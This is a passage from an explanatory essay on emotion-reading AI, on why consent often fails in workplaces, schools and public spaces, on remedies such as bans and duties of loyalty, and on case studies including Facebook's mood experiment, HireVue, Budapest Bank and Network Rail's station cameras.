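But people who don't know that software has scored their feelings can't dispute the score, and they won't complain to a regulator that might investigate. Wright doubts that transparency is enough, but regards scrutiny of the algorithms and the scientific claims about them as essential. Wright could criticise vibraimage in detail partly because its distributor sold it openly, answered questions and let a sceptical researcher take the test.

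A sign can also help people who never read it. If one customer asks the manager what the camera is for, or a journalist photographs the notice, the answers may benefit everyone who walked past. Even a bare notice makes this possible, so it is worth requiring where a company can't ask each person.

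## When is consent not enough?

A company can get people's agreement by asking for permission, but not by posting a sign. In *Murky Consent*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2024) borrows a phrase from the philosopher Heidi Hurd, who called consent "moral magic" because it turns a trespass into a dinner party. But Solove thinks that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction, and that laws which accept it give companies power they should not have.

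Consent justifies analyzing people's emotions only if they are free to refuse, know what they are agreeing to, can understand it and have a real chance to answer. Many of the places where companies want to use emotional AI fail at least one of these conditions.

### When refusing costs too much

Suppose the phone company wants to analyse the voices of its own agents, and gives each of them a consent form promising that refusing will have no consequences. An agent whose contract ends next month can't test that promise, and the manager who collects the forms also decides on renewals. The manager may never hold a refusal against anyone, but agents who worry about this will sign anyway, and nobody can tell their signatures from those of agents who are happy to take part.

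According to Solove, the board of EU privacy regulators holds that consent can't justify most processing of personal data at work. Consent remains a problem even when employers mean well. Employers hope that emotional AI will protect staff well-being, and Katirai also reports expectations that AI tools for managing emotions will make staff more productive. An employee who would welcome help with stress may not want the person who sets their targets to know about it.

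Job applicants are in a weaker position than employees because an employer can reject them without giving a reason. An employer could offer a human interview to anyone who refuses the software. That would be a real alternative if the employer treated applicants who refuse the same as those who accept, but applicants have no way to check.

The people who most mind emotional AI at work may also be the least able to refuse it. Mantello and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more accepting of it, and these people can also most easily turn down a job.

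Pupils have even less choice. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools* (December 2026) examines schools that ask parents to approve technologies such as facial recognition and emotion recognition. Parents who object can in theory choose another school, but the others nearby may belong to the same authority and use the same technology, charge fees or be religious. Home schooling takes time, money and skill, and parents who simply keep a child at home may face prosecution, because most countries make some schooling compulsory. Privacy International also points out that state schools are public authorities, and that consent given to a public authority may not count as freely given under EU law.

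A camera at the front of a classroom films everybody, so a school that let pupils opt out and stay in the lesson would have to seat them out of the camera's view. This would show the whole class whose parents had objected.

Some pupils have also resisted emotion monitoring by faking interest. The Education Data Futures essay *Automated empathy in education* (McStay, 2022) describes ARTICLE 19's findings on pilot projects in China. Pupils monitored by Hanwang Education's Class Care System pretended to be interested and gamed the software to earn rewards. Neither pupils nor teachers liked emotion monitoring in class. Some had privacy concerns, and teachers couldn't tell from a low attention score whether the content or their delivery was at fault. The rewards gave pupils an extra reason to pretend, so other schools may see less of it. Still, pupils who fake interest for the camera have given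 little consent of their own, even if their parents signed a form.

### Ten workers and a mood score

Consent can fail even when an employer keeps its promise and punishes nobody. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) explains how, using the economic idea of unravelling. In a standard example, a buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but can't open it before paying. Sellers may stay silent about the number, but they face stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. Buyers then assume that any silent seller has fewer than 100, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one.

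The same thing can happen with feelings. In an invented example, ten workers have mood scores from 1 to 10, one at each score, and their manager pays each a bonus of £10 per point. Workers may keep their scores private, and the manager then assumes they have the average score of everyone who has not shared theirs. Before anyone shares a score, that average is 5.5, so each worker gets £55.

| Round | Workers still refusing | Score the manager assumes | Workers who now gain by agreeing |
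|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | None |

By the end, only the worker with the lowest score is still refusing, and the refusal tells the manager exactly what that score is.

The company pays £550 in total before and after. Workers 6 to 10 gain between £5 and £45 each, and workers 1 to 5 lose the same amounts. Workers 2 to 5 all said yes, with good reason, because the others' agreement had made refusing more expensive. Yet all four are worse off than if the manager had never asked. They may have understood the system perfectly, and the manager never threatened them. A right to withdraw doesn't help either, because anyone who withdraws looks as if they have something to hide.

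Some people would say that the manager did penalise the refusers, by assuming the worst about them. A stricter promise could prevent this by guaranteeing £55 to everyone who refuses, whatever the others do. Workers 1 to 5 would then refuse, workers 6 to 10 would share their scores, and the company would pay £675. Protecting refusers in this way costs the employer money, which is a reason to doubt that many employers will do it.

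The scores do not have to be accurate, as long as the manager believes in them and can check that workers have not altered them. Software that measures little more than how often people smile could produce the same result.

Peppet saw early signs of unravelling in other industries. An American insurer gave up to 25% off to drivers who let a device record their driving, and Peppet asks how long it will be before refusing the device amounts to admitting bad habits. A company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected almost everyone to join because, one executive said, opting out "puts more of a flag on you". In *The Quantified Self* (The Health Care Blog, 2011), Peppet asks whether courts will one day demand mood data, and whether people might have to track themselves to prove that they are good parents.

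Several things can slow unravelling or stop it partway. A worker who has never used the software may not know their score, so a refusal might only mean that they are unsure. A free trial would remove that explanation. Buyers must also be able to guess what silence means. Before American law required nutrition labels on salad dressing, low-fat dressings carried them and fattier ones often did not, so shoppers couldn't tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. Silence is easier to interpret when scores run from 1 to 10, because everyone knows the lowest value.

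Shared beliefs can also keep people from disclosing information. Some American colleges have made it optional to submit scores from the SAT, an admissions test. A study of about 3,000 applicants found that Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold their scores, even reasonably good ones. The researchers suggested that these groups may regard the test as unfair. Workers who think emotional AI is biased might refuse for the same reason, but a manager who doesn't know why may still assume their scores are low. Peppet expects unravelling to be slow and uneven, but doubts that such norms will last where the information is worth money.

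### When people don't know what they are agreeing to

Most people do not read what they accept. Solove cites a 2008 estimate that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person about 200 hours a year, and notices have grown longer since then. Only one or two in every thousand online software shoppers open the licence agreement. Requiring shoppers to click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by just 1%.

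Making privacy notices shorter and clearer may not be enough. When Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simpler versions of a privacy notice, the changes had essentially no effect on what people understood or how much they were willing to disclose. False beliefs also make informed consent harder. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of respondents thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential.

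This evidence concerns online documents that people come across while trying to do something else. A four-sentence notice above a shelf of printer ink is more likely to work, because shoppers can see the camera it describes, though it would work less well if every shelf had a notice.

Even people who read a consent form carefully can't weigh uses that nobody has mentioned or thought of yet. In an essay for Education Data Futures, McStay warns that companies use inferences about pupils' emotions to train their own software for purposes outside education, such as testing how people react to adverts. A parent who agrees to software that spots bored pupils has probably not considered whether their child's facial expressions should be used for advertising.

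Harm can also build up from many small disclosures. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2012) criticises privacy self-management, the policy of giving people rights and leaving them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their data. People make these decisions one at a time, but much of the harm comes from combining different organisations' data. A driver might not mind that the car detects irritation, the phone detects tiredness and a music service knows which songs they play at night. An insurer who bought all three sets of data could form a picture of the driver's mental health that the driver never agreed to reveal.

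Experts are little better at making these decisions. Solove admits that he does not know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. To decide well, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and then do the same for thousands of other organisations.

Patients can reasonably consent to an operation they don't fully understand because the surgeon has a professional duty to act in their interest. A company that analyses its customers' moods usually has no such duty, which weakens the comparison with surgery as a defence of consent.

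### When someone else has to decide

Young children can't judge what it means for a toy or a classroom camera to read their feelings, so adults decide for them. The law sometimes specifies how. Under the UK's *Protection of Freedoms Act 2012*, a school that wants to process a child's biometric information needs the consent of at least one parent, and must not go ahead if any parent objects, even if another has consented.

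How well parental consent protects children depends on how well parents represent them. *She's a child my decision*, a small interview study carried out in North-East England in 2017, found that many parents thought protecting their children's privacy was mainly their job. But they often gave schools permission to use a child's information without asking the child, even when the child was old enough to have a view. The study did not deal with emotional AI, but the finding matters more when the information is about feelings, because a twelve-year-old knows better than their parents what it is like to have a camera assess their mood all day.

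Toys raise a further difficulty because the parent who gives consent is also the customer. A toy that reports when a child is sad may reassure a parent but take away the child's chance to keep something private. McStay and Rosner, who have studied such toys, were among the researchers at the Emotional AI Lab who sent evidence on children and emotional AI to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child. The committee's 2021 guidance on children's rights in the digital world treats emotion analytics as interfering with children's privacy and freedom of thought. Those rights belong to the child, which implies that a parent can't sign them all away.

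The likely benefit to children is also smaller than the packaging may suggest. Drawing on Barrett and colleagues, McStay writes in an essay for Education Data Futures that face-reading software does especially badly with children, who are still learning to express emotion.

Some adults temporarily lose the ability to decide for themselves. A patient with bipolar disorder might agree, while well, to let a clinic monitor their voice for early signs of mania, then tell the clinic to stop during a manic episode. Obeying would end the monitoring when it is most useful, but refusing would take away the patient's right to withdraw. The best answer is probably to ask the patient beforehand which instruction should count, and to name a relative or doctor who can end the monitoring if it starts to do harm.

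### When there are too many people to ask

Suppose 50,000 people walk through a railway station each day, and an advertiser wants to read their faces. Asking each of them for consent would take about 139 hours a day, at ten seconds per person. Putting up a sign would be quicker, but few commuters who objected could avoid the station.

Letting people opt out creates another problem. A camera that ignores the people who refused has to recognise them, so a system that identifies nobody would have to start identifying the people who wanted to be left alone. The advertiser could instead put the camera in a marked area away from the main route and analyse only people who choose to enter it. Consent would then work well, though the advertiser would analyse far fewer faces.

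Many organisations ask individuals for consent, and Solove argues that frequent requests make people less careful with each one. Many people accept cookie banners on European websites, for example, just to make them go away. So the more a law relies on consent, the less meaningful each agreement becomes. Documented consent may even do harm if it encourages companies to use the data more aggressively.

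Software could answer consent requests on people's behalf, as in the app that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Earlier attempts, such as the "Do Not Track" setting in web browsers, became irrelevant. Solove thinks a program could easily carry out a decision to refuse everything, but doubts that it could weigh risks and benefits as a person would. A blanket refusal would still be useful for emotional AI, because many people want one.

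Susser argues in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* that privacy decisions often involve an interest of society as a whole, and that individuals should not be the ones to make them. One example is whether people can cross a city without software judging their mood, since no commuter can decide that alone.

### What could protect people instead?

Each of the main alternatives repairs some failures of consent and leaves others.

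| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in a setting, such as work or school | Pressure to agree, and unravelling if the ban also covers use | People lose uses they wanted |
| Consent by a union or other group | Individual pressure, and part of unravelling | Members who disagree, and people with no group |
| Duty of loyalty on the deployer | Unread notices and unforeseen uses | Somebody has to enforce it |
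| Processing on the person's own device | Reuse of the data and the number of recipients | Demands to see the result |

The EU has banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The wording of such a ban matters, as the example of the ten workers shows. Peppet distinguishes rules against asking for information, disclosing it and using it. Some American laws stop employers from asking applicants about disabilities or marital status, but rules against asking rarely prevent unravelling, because people with good news volunteer it. If the law only stopped the manager from asking for mood scores, worker 10 could still mention a perfect score at the annual review, and the others would feel pressure to follow. A rule against disclosure would stop worker 10 but would restrict what people may say about themselves. A rule against using the scores would let everyone talk about them but remove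 the reward for doing so.

Such a rule is hard to enforce, since a manager can always give another reason for a promotion. It is easier to check whether a company has installed the software. The strongest protection would therefore ban employers both from running emotional AI in the workplace and from acting on scores that workers bring in from elsewhere.

If a union turns the software down for all ten workers, the manager learns nothing about any one of them. The union can also bargain, for example by agreeing to anonymous team averages on condition that no manager sees individual scores. But it may accept monitoring in return for better pay against some members' wishes, and its refusal won't stop worker 10 from volunteering a score. Job applicants and casual staff, who are among the people who most need protection, often have no union.

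A duty of loyalty would require companies to put the interests of the people whose data they use ahead of their own. It is one of four duties that Solove would attach to what he calls murky consent, a weak form of permission that regulators could declare invalid. The other three would require companies to ask for consent more carefully when the risk is greater, respect people's reasonable expectations, and avoid unreasonable risks to individuals or society.

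A duty of loyalty would let the phone company send an angry caller to a more patient agent, but not use the same score to find callers too tired to refuse a bad deal. Using pupils' faces to test adverts would probably fail the test of reasonable expectations, even if the contract mentioned it. Unlike better notices, these duties also protect people who never read the notice.

Companies would complain that they couldn't know in advance what was allowed. Solove thinks this uncertainty is good because it would make them cautious, but concedes that the duties would need rigorous enforcement. A large firm can hire lawyers and accept the legal risk, while a small developer of a useful product might give up. A duty of loyalty also suits employers poorly, because a manager who has to choose which workers to dismiss can't put each worker's interests first.

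Processing on the person's own device means that a phone or watch analyses the signals and sends nothing to anyone else. If the device really sends nothing, a company cannot reuse the recordings or combine them with other data. But this would do little for the ten workers. Each could have a private score on their own watch, and the manager could still offer £10 a point to anyone willing to show it. Peppet argues that this kind of control can itself undo people's privacy, because anyone who controls their own data can be pressured to disclose it.

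Schools also need someone to examine products before families see them. A report for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, recommends that schools assess the ethics and privacy of a technology before they introduce it. It also recommends that contracts bar companies from significantly changing their terms without notifying schools, children and parents again and letting them stop the data processing. This gives the work to schools, which can demand answers from a supplier when an individual parent usually can't.

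### Is a ban paternalistic?

The main objection to bans is that they override people's decisions. Some workers would gladly share a good mood score for a bonus, and some parents might want a school to use software that helps their autistic child recognise emotions. Solove takes this objection seriously because nearly everyone decides about privacy with poor information and under some pressure, so a law that cancelled every flawed choice would leave people with hardly any choices.

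One reply is that the law already removes some options without treating adults like children. In Solove's example, people may buy unhealthy food but can't consent to buying tainted food. Nobody expects shoppers to test their groceries for poison, and most people are no better able to test an emotion detector.

A stronger reply is that paternalism means restricting people for their own good, while a ban on mood scores at work mainly protects them from the effects of other people's choices. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher whom opponents of paternalism most often cite, defended people's freedom in matters that affect only themselves or others who freely agree. Worker 10's decision to share a score affects the other nine without their free agreement, because it lowers what the manager assumes about them. Without the ban, workers 2 to 5 can refuse only by looking worse than they are, and worker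 1 reveals the lowest score by refusing.

Under the ban, worker 10 loses £45 compared with the bonus scheme, and may fairly ask why a real strength should not count. The answer must be that worker 10's gain came entirely from colleagues, and that the scheme stopped all ten workers from keeping their feelings private at work. That answer would be weaker if the scores measured something the job required, such as whether a lorry driver is awake.

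A ban on emotional AI use by employers and schools can still leave individuals free to use it. A worker can use a mood app at home, and a family can use the autism software there. A school could make an exception for the classroom if the family asks for the software, the results go only to the people helping the child, and no other pupil is on camera. Consent can work there because a family that doesn't want the software never asks for it, and nobody learns anything from that.

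## Where have commercial uses conflicted with people's rights?

Most commercial uses of emotional AI begin because a company wants to learn something, not because a family or a worker has asked for help. The company gains from the analysis, but the people it analyses may gain nothing. In the best-documented disputes, critics or regulators said that companies had told people too little or given them no real way to refuse.

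### What companies gain from reading feelings

An advertiser can see from sales figures whether a campaign worked, but not which part of it did. If software estimates viewers' reactions second by second, the advertiser can cut a boring scene before paying for airtime. Shops want similar information about their shelves and displays. According to Greene, some stores were already using estimates of shoppers' moods in 2019 to choose adverts for public screens.

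Emotional AI mostly saves employers time. A recruiter with 5,000 applicants for 50 jobs can't interview them all, but software can rank recorded interviews overnight. Call-centre supervisors may have time to listen to only a small sample of calls, whereas software can score every call and identify customers who might be about to leave. It can also rate the agents, so a company can use one product to monitor both its customers and its staff.

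McStay suggests that, as a broad rule, emotional AI could be used wherever understanding emotion has some value. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* reports a forecast that the global market will triple to nine billion dollars by 2030.

Companies also have a reason to keep quiet about what they do, because a shop or recruiter that discloses that it analyses people's faces may lose customers or applicants to a competitor that says nothing. Greene cites a 2019 poll in which 15% of Americans found it acceptable for advertisers to use facial recognition to see how people respond to public adverts, while 54% did not. Some of the objectors may have been thinking of identification rather than emotion. In a British poll from the same year, 4% approved of analysing job candidates' faces for mood and personality.

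### How a sales target can exploit feelings

The Hume Initiative's principle of emotional primacy exists because software tuned for sales can learn to exploit people's feelings. An invented example shows how this could happen. A shopping app estimates whether each customer is calm or feeling low, and software decides when to send offers:

| | Customer is calm | Customer is feeling low |
|---|---|---|
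| Offers sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Purchases | 20 | 30 |
| Purchases the customer later regrets | 2 | 15 |
| Purchases the customer is still glad of | 18 | 15 |

The developer has tuned the software to raise sales. The software tests offers in customers' calm and low moments, then shifts them to the low moments, when they sell 50% more. The sales figures don't reflect regret unless customers return what they bought. If the developer had counted only purchases that customers were still glad of a month later, the same software would have chosen the calm moments.

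Removing the emotion detector wouldn't remove the danger entirely. The software might detect that customers buy more at two in the morning after an hour of scrolling, and target many of the same people without labelling any emotion. An emotion score makes such patterns easier to find. The risk grows if the app also selects what customers see, because it may detect that certain content lowers their mood before an offer arrives. There is little evidence that companies do this, but Facebook has tested one step, whether changing what people see changes the emotions they express.

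### Facebook's News Feed

Facebook's software chooses which friends' posts people see in the News Feed, and the company tests changes to find out what people engage with most. In January 2012, Adam Kramer of Facebook ran one such test with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to learn whether emotional posts are more engaging and whether emotions spread between people online. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper in June 2014. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded to the criticism that followed with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

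In a week-long experiment on 689,003 people, Facebook hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each time someone opened the News Feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. The software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words, so "I'm not happy" could count as positive.

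People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words and fewer negative ones. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions can spread through text alone. But they measured words, and people whose friends seem less cheerful may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse.

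People also wrote 3.3% fewer words when the software hid positive posts and 0.3% fewer when it hid negative ones. This result matters more commercially, because a ranking system tuned to keep people writing would learn to show them emotional posts, especially positive ones.

Facebook didn't tell participants about the experiment. Kramer and colleagues counted users' agreement to the Data Use Policy, which is required to open an account, as informed consent. Verma was concerned that the company's practices may not have been "fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out. But as a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow the American rules on research with human participants. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. As a result, no independent body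 had to check whether people had agreed.

The journal did not retract the paper. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had given no consent beyond the standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. In a reply that appears in *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, Kramer wrote that "our goal was never to upset anyone", that the benefits of the research might not have justified the anxiety it caused, and that Facebook had improved its internal reviews since 2012.

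### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue, an American recruiting company, records job applicants answering questions on video and scores them for employers. *In re HireVue*, by the campaign group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), summarizes EPIC's 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. According to the summary, HireVue stated that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including data on intonation and emotions, and claimed to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". Facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of the score, and language for the rest. More than 700 employers used HireVue's assessments.

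Facial expression can decide who gets a job even when it makes up a minority of the overall score. Suppose one applicant scores 80 for language and 40 for facial expression, while another scores 75 and 60. If facial expression counts for 30%, the second applicant wins by 70.5 to 68 despite giving weaker answers. If it counts for 10%, the first wins by 76 to 73.5.

HireVue told the public that it did not use facial recognition. EPIC called this deceptive, because the FTC applies the term "facial recognition" to software that analyses expressions or emotions, even if it doesn't identify anyone. Applicants could not see their scores or learn how the software produced them. EPIC also alleged that they had no opportunity to opt out.

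In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis from its new assessments. EPIC (2021) reported that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry over the practice. Zuloaga (2021), the company's chief data scientist, gave a different reason in *Industry leadership*, a statement on its website: for most jobs, the visual analysis HireVue had been running on applicants had far less correlation with performance than other parts of the assessment, and it added little to what the software could learn from language. In SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, Zuloaga said there was a correlation in some customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter.

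HireVue continued to analyze what applicants say. It commissioned an outside audit of one assessment, which found that the assessment worked "as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors also recommended checking for bias against particular accents, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). They found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which the software struggled to score and disproportionately sent to human reviewers. In an article copied by the AI Incident Database, Zuloaga acknowledged that it may be harder to tell whether something like a stutter affects the system.

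Applicants also went to court in Illinois, where a state law requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric identifiers. In February 2024, a federal judge let most of the claims in one suit go ahead (Epstein Becker Green, *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*). In January 2026, three applicants dropped a proposed class action against HireVue, two months after a judge had refused to dismiss it (Bloomberg Law, *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection*, 2026). Refusing to dismiss a suit means only that the allegations would break the law if they were true, and the three applicants' case ended before anyone tested whether they were.

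### Budapest Bank's customer calls

Budapest Bank ran a real version of the phone company's system. The Hungarian data protection authority summarises the case in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The bank recorded all customer service calls, and every night software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how each customer had felt. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied. Employees picked people from the ranking to call back and ask what was wrong. The software stored the results with the recordings for 45 days.

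The bank also used the analysis to monitor call quality, prevent complaints and rate the staff who answered the phones, according to the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

The bank knew when it planned the system that customers would receive no information about the emotion analysis and have no way to object to it. Its impact assessment had concluded that the analysis posed a high risk to people's fundamental rights. The assessment listed safeguards, such as informing customers and letting them object, but the bank did not implement them.

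The regulator decided in February 2022 that the bank had seriously breached the GDPR over a long period. It ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions, and to continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the law. It also fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, which CMS lists as Hungary's highest fine under the GDPR.

Calling unhappy customers may well be good service, but a customer who sounded angry because of a barking dog would also have moved up the bank's call list, and would not have known why the bank was calling.

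### Cameras at British railway stations

In 2022, Network Rail, the government-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras at major stations. Cisco's *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023) covers six of the stations: Euston, Waterloo, Leeds, Manchester Piccadilly, Reading and Glasgow Central. Most of the cameras' tasks had nothing to do with emotion. At Reading, they recorded seven people climbing over a wall, which helped to justify a barrier. After the cameras arrived, bicycle theft there fell by 72% from the previous year.

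One camera at each station, usually near the ticket gates, also took snapshots of people as they crossed an invisible line. The system sent these to Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis software, to estimate gender, age range and emotion. Cisco suggested that the emotion results could measure passenger satisfaction and that the data could increase revenue from advertising and shops. It couldn't measure accuracy because it didn't know which images had gone to Amazon. Amazon claimed accuracy of more than 80%, but this depended heavily on clear views of people's faces.

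Passengers found out about the trial in June 2024, when the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained documents through a freedom of information request. The group's head of research called them "unwitting commuters" in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024). To avoid the camera, a passenger would have had to know where it was and perhaps use a different gate.

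Network Rail disputes part of this account. A spokesperson said the system did not analyse emotions, according to *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (Lancefield, 2024). It did record passengers' gender and age range, but Network Rail has ended that part of the programme. Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways* reports that Purple Transform, which supplied the analysis platform, said it ruled out emotion detection during the trials and stored no images.

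Cisco, by contrast, listed emotion among the analysis's results, though it noted that people viewed this feature "with more caution". Both accounts might be true if the software could produce emotion scores but nobody turned the feature on or used the results. Passengers can't tell which account is right, and a public notice at the start of the trial would have given them something to check. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator.

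### Lytx's cameras in lorry cabs

Lytx sold American transport firms cameras that watched lorry drivers in their cabs. Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025) describes how a group of drivers alleged that the cameras scanned the geometry of their faces. The dispute was about monitoring drivers, not reading their emotions, but a company could use the same video to look for anger or stress.

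The drivers said they had not received adequate notice or been properly asked for consent, as Illinois law requires. They worked for Lytx's customers, so any who objected would probably have had to raise it with their employer. In July 2025 a federal judge approved a $4.25 million settlement, which doesn't establish that the allegations were true.

Future payouts in Illinois may be smaller. Under an amendment passed in August 2024, a company is liable once per person rather than once per scan, according to Milberg's *Final Approval Given to Truckers' $4.25M Lytx BIPA Settlement*. A driver whose face a camera scanned 50 times a day for 200 days could previously have claimed for 10,000 violations, and can now claim for one. The change protects companies from ruinous damages over a missing consent form, but gives them less reason to ask for consent properly.

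### Patents for reading workers' moods

The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026), a column from the Financial Times, lists recent filings by large technology companies for ways to read workers' moods. Microsoft's would record body language and facial expressions in meetings, Amazon's would track emotions through the voice, and Nvidia's would infer them from audio. Meta's describes a wearable device that analyses its wearer's emotions by recording their voice and surroundings.

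ITPro's *Microsoft patents tech to combat employee stress* describes an earlier example, a service that would use data such as heart rate and blood pressure to calculate an employee's "anxiety score" during tasks like writing an email. The service might then suggest a break.

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention. It does not show that a company has built a product or used it on anyone. Companies often file patents to block rivals or gain bargaining power, and the Irish Times notes that companies never commercialise most of them. The filings are better evidence of what engineers think is possible and what their employers think is worth protecting. In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) studied such patents to anticipate problems, and they warn that the technology's failures can be invisible and may influence high-stakes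 decisions about workers.

Imentiv AI, a start-up in California, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices, so HireVue's withdrawal did not end the practice. The Decoder reports that the emotion AI company MorphCast moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU banned most emotion recognition at work. The ban still covers employers who use such software in the EU, but the United States has no equivalent.

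The consulting firm Gartner estimates that nearly two-thirds of large American companies monitor their employees in some way. The estimate includes location tracking and keystroke logging, so it doesn't show how many companies read emotions. Workers can sometimes limit monitoring even where the law does not. In 2026 Meta said it had scaled back a plan to collect its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes after employees complained.

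### How companies defend their uses

Advertising research is the commercial use of emotional AI that companies can most easily defend. A research firm can recruit volunteers to watch adverts while a camera records their faces. The volunteers know the purpose, can stop, and can refuse without being denied a job or a train journey.

Unreliable software is also less of a problem for panels. If it misses a third of smiles at random, the average across 500 viewers can still show which advert people smiled at more, because the software misses about the same share for each. The comparison fails if the errors differ between adverts, for example because one makes people frown in concentration and the software mistakes this for anger. A recruiter can't rely on averages, because each score affects one applicant.

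People may behave differently in a panel than in a shop, which gives advertisers a reason to use cameras in public. McStay describes how emotion tracking spread from research facilities to online services and physical places. Companies usually defend its use in public by saying they keep only anonymous counts. Deleting every image immediately reduces the risk of leaks and later misuse. But people can't see whether a system does this, and anonymous results can still affect how a company treats a group, as in the example of the commuters.

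Companies have also withdrawn some products. Besides HireVue's change, Microsoft decided in 2022 to withdraw the part of its face analysis service that inferred emotions. These decisions show that companies can respond to evidence and criticism, but they don't bind competitors, and they came after customers had already used the products.

The claimed benefits vary in how much they help the people whose feelings the software reads. HireVue presents its assessments as a way to remove bias from hiring, which would help applicants if it worked. Budapest Bank could say that it solved customers' problems by calling them back, but it could have asked every customer at the end of the call whether they were satisfied. That would have missed people who hung up or ignored the question, but those who answered would have chosen what to tell the bank.

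Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told an Irish Times columnist that cameras that track expressions could be useful if employers don't use them for "negative feedback". He also thinks workers are less likely to object if employers involve them in the decision. Both conditions are sensible, but workers would find it hard to check whether employers were meeting the first.

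### Would asking or telling people have helped?

| Case | What notice or consent could have fixed | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | People could have chosen whether to join the experiment | Software that ranks posts by engagement every day |
| HireVue | Applicants could have learned that software scored their faces, and challenged the result | Fear of losing the job by refusing, and a measure that added little |
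| Budapest Bank | Customers could have refused the emotion analysis | Ratings of the bank's own staff, and a lack of other safeguards |
| Network Rail | Passengers could have asked questions or complained sooner | No easy way to refuse |
| Lytx | The company could have met the legal requirement that the drivers said it broke | Pressure from employers to sign |

Consent would have helped most at Budapest Bank. A recorded message could have asked callers whether the bank might analyse their voices for signs of dissatisfaction, and callers who refused would still have reached an agent. But consent alone wouldn't have satisfied the regulator, which also found that the bank had done nothing effective to reduce the risks.

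Facebook could also have asked. Its researchers might have worried that too few people would agree for them to detect such a small effect. In the main results, the difference between the groups was about 2% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small:

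2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 39,200

Facebook could have run the main experiment with consent. With four groups, it would have needed about 157,000 volunteers, less than a quarter of the number of people it used. It could have told them that their News Feed might change at some point in the next few months without saying how, and explained the experiment afterwards. The volunteers might not have been typical users, and detecting the smaller effects would have required far more people.

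Consent would have helped HireVue's applicants and Lytx's drivers much less, because their jobs were at stake. HireVue's own test of whether facial analysis predicted job performance helped the applicants more than a consent form could have. If the company had finished that test before selling the feature, it might never have scored anyone's face.

A sign at the stations would not have let most passengers avoid the cameras. Network Rail could have kept the cameras that helped to prevent trespassing and theft without using emotion analysis, and it could have asked some passengers whether they were satisfied.

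## What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, came too late for all five of these cases. Its first rules on emotional AI took effect in February 2025. The Act bans some uses, sets conditions for the others and makes companies tell people about them. It requires consent only when a company tests an unfinished high-risk system on the public. Otherwise, any duty to ask people in the EU before reading their feelings comes mainly from the GDPR, the 2016 law on personal data.

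### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It uses "emotions" broadly. The preamble lists happiness, anger, shame, contempt and amusement, among others, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that a company can't avoid the rules by claiming to detect an "angry attitude". The Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, so the definition covers a camera that checks whether a lorry driver is angry but not one that checks whether the driver is falling asleep.

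Detecting visible movements isn't emotion recognition either, unless someone uses them to infer a feeling. In one of the draft's examples, a broadcaster can count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera without falling under the definition. A shop that counts smiles in front of a display is harder to classify, because it presumably wants to know whether shoppers liked the display. The distinction fits the evidence on faces, but it also gives sellers a reason to rename "happiness" as "smile rate". An inspector would then have to find out what the shop does with the figures.

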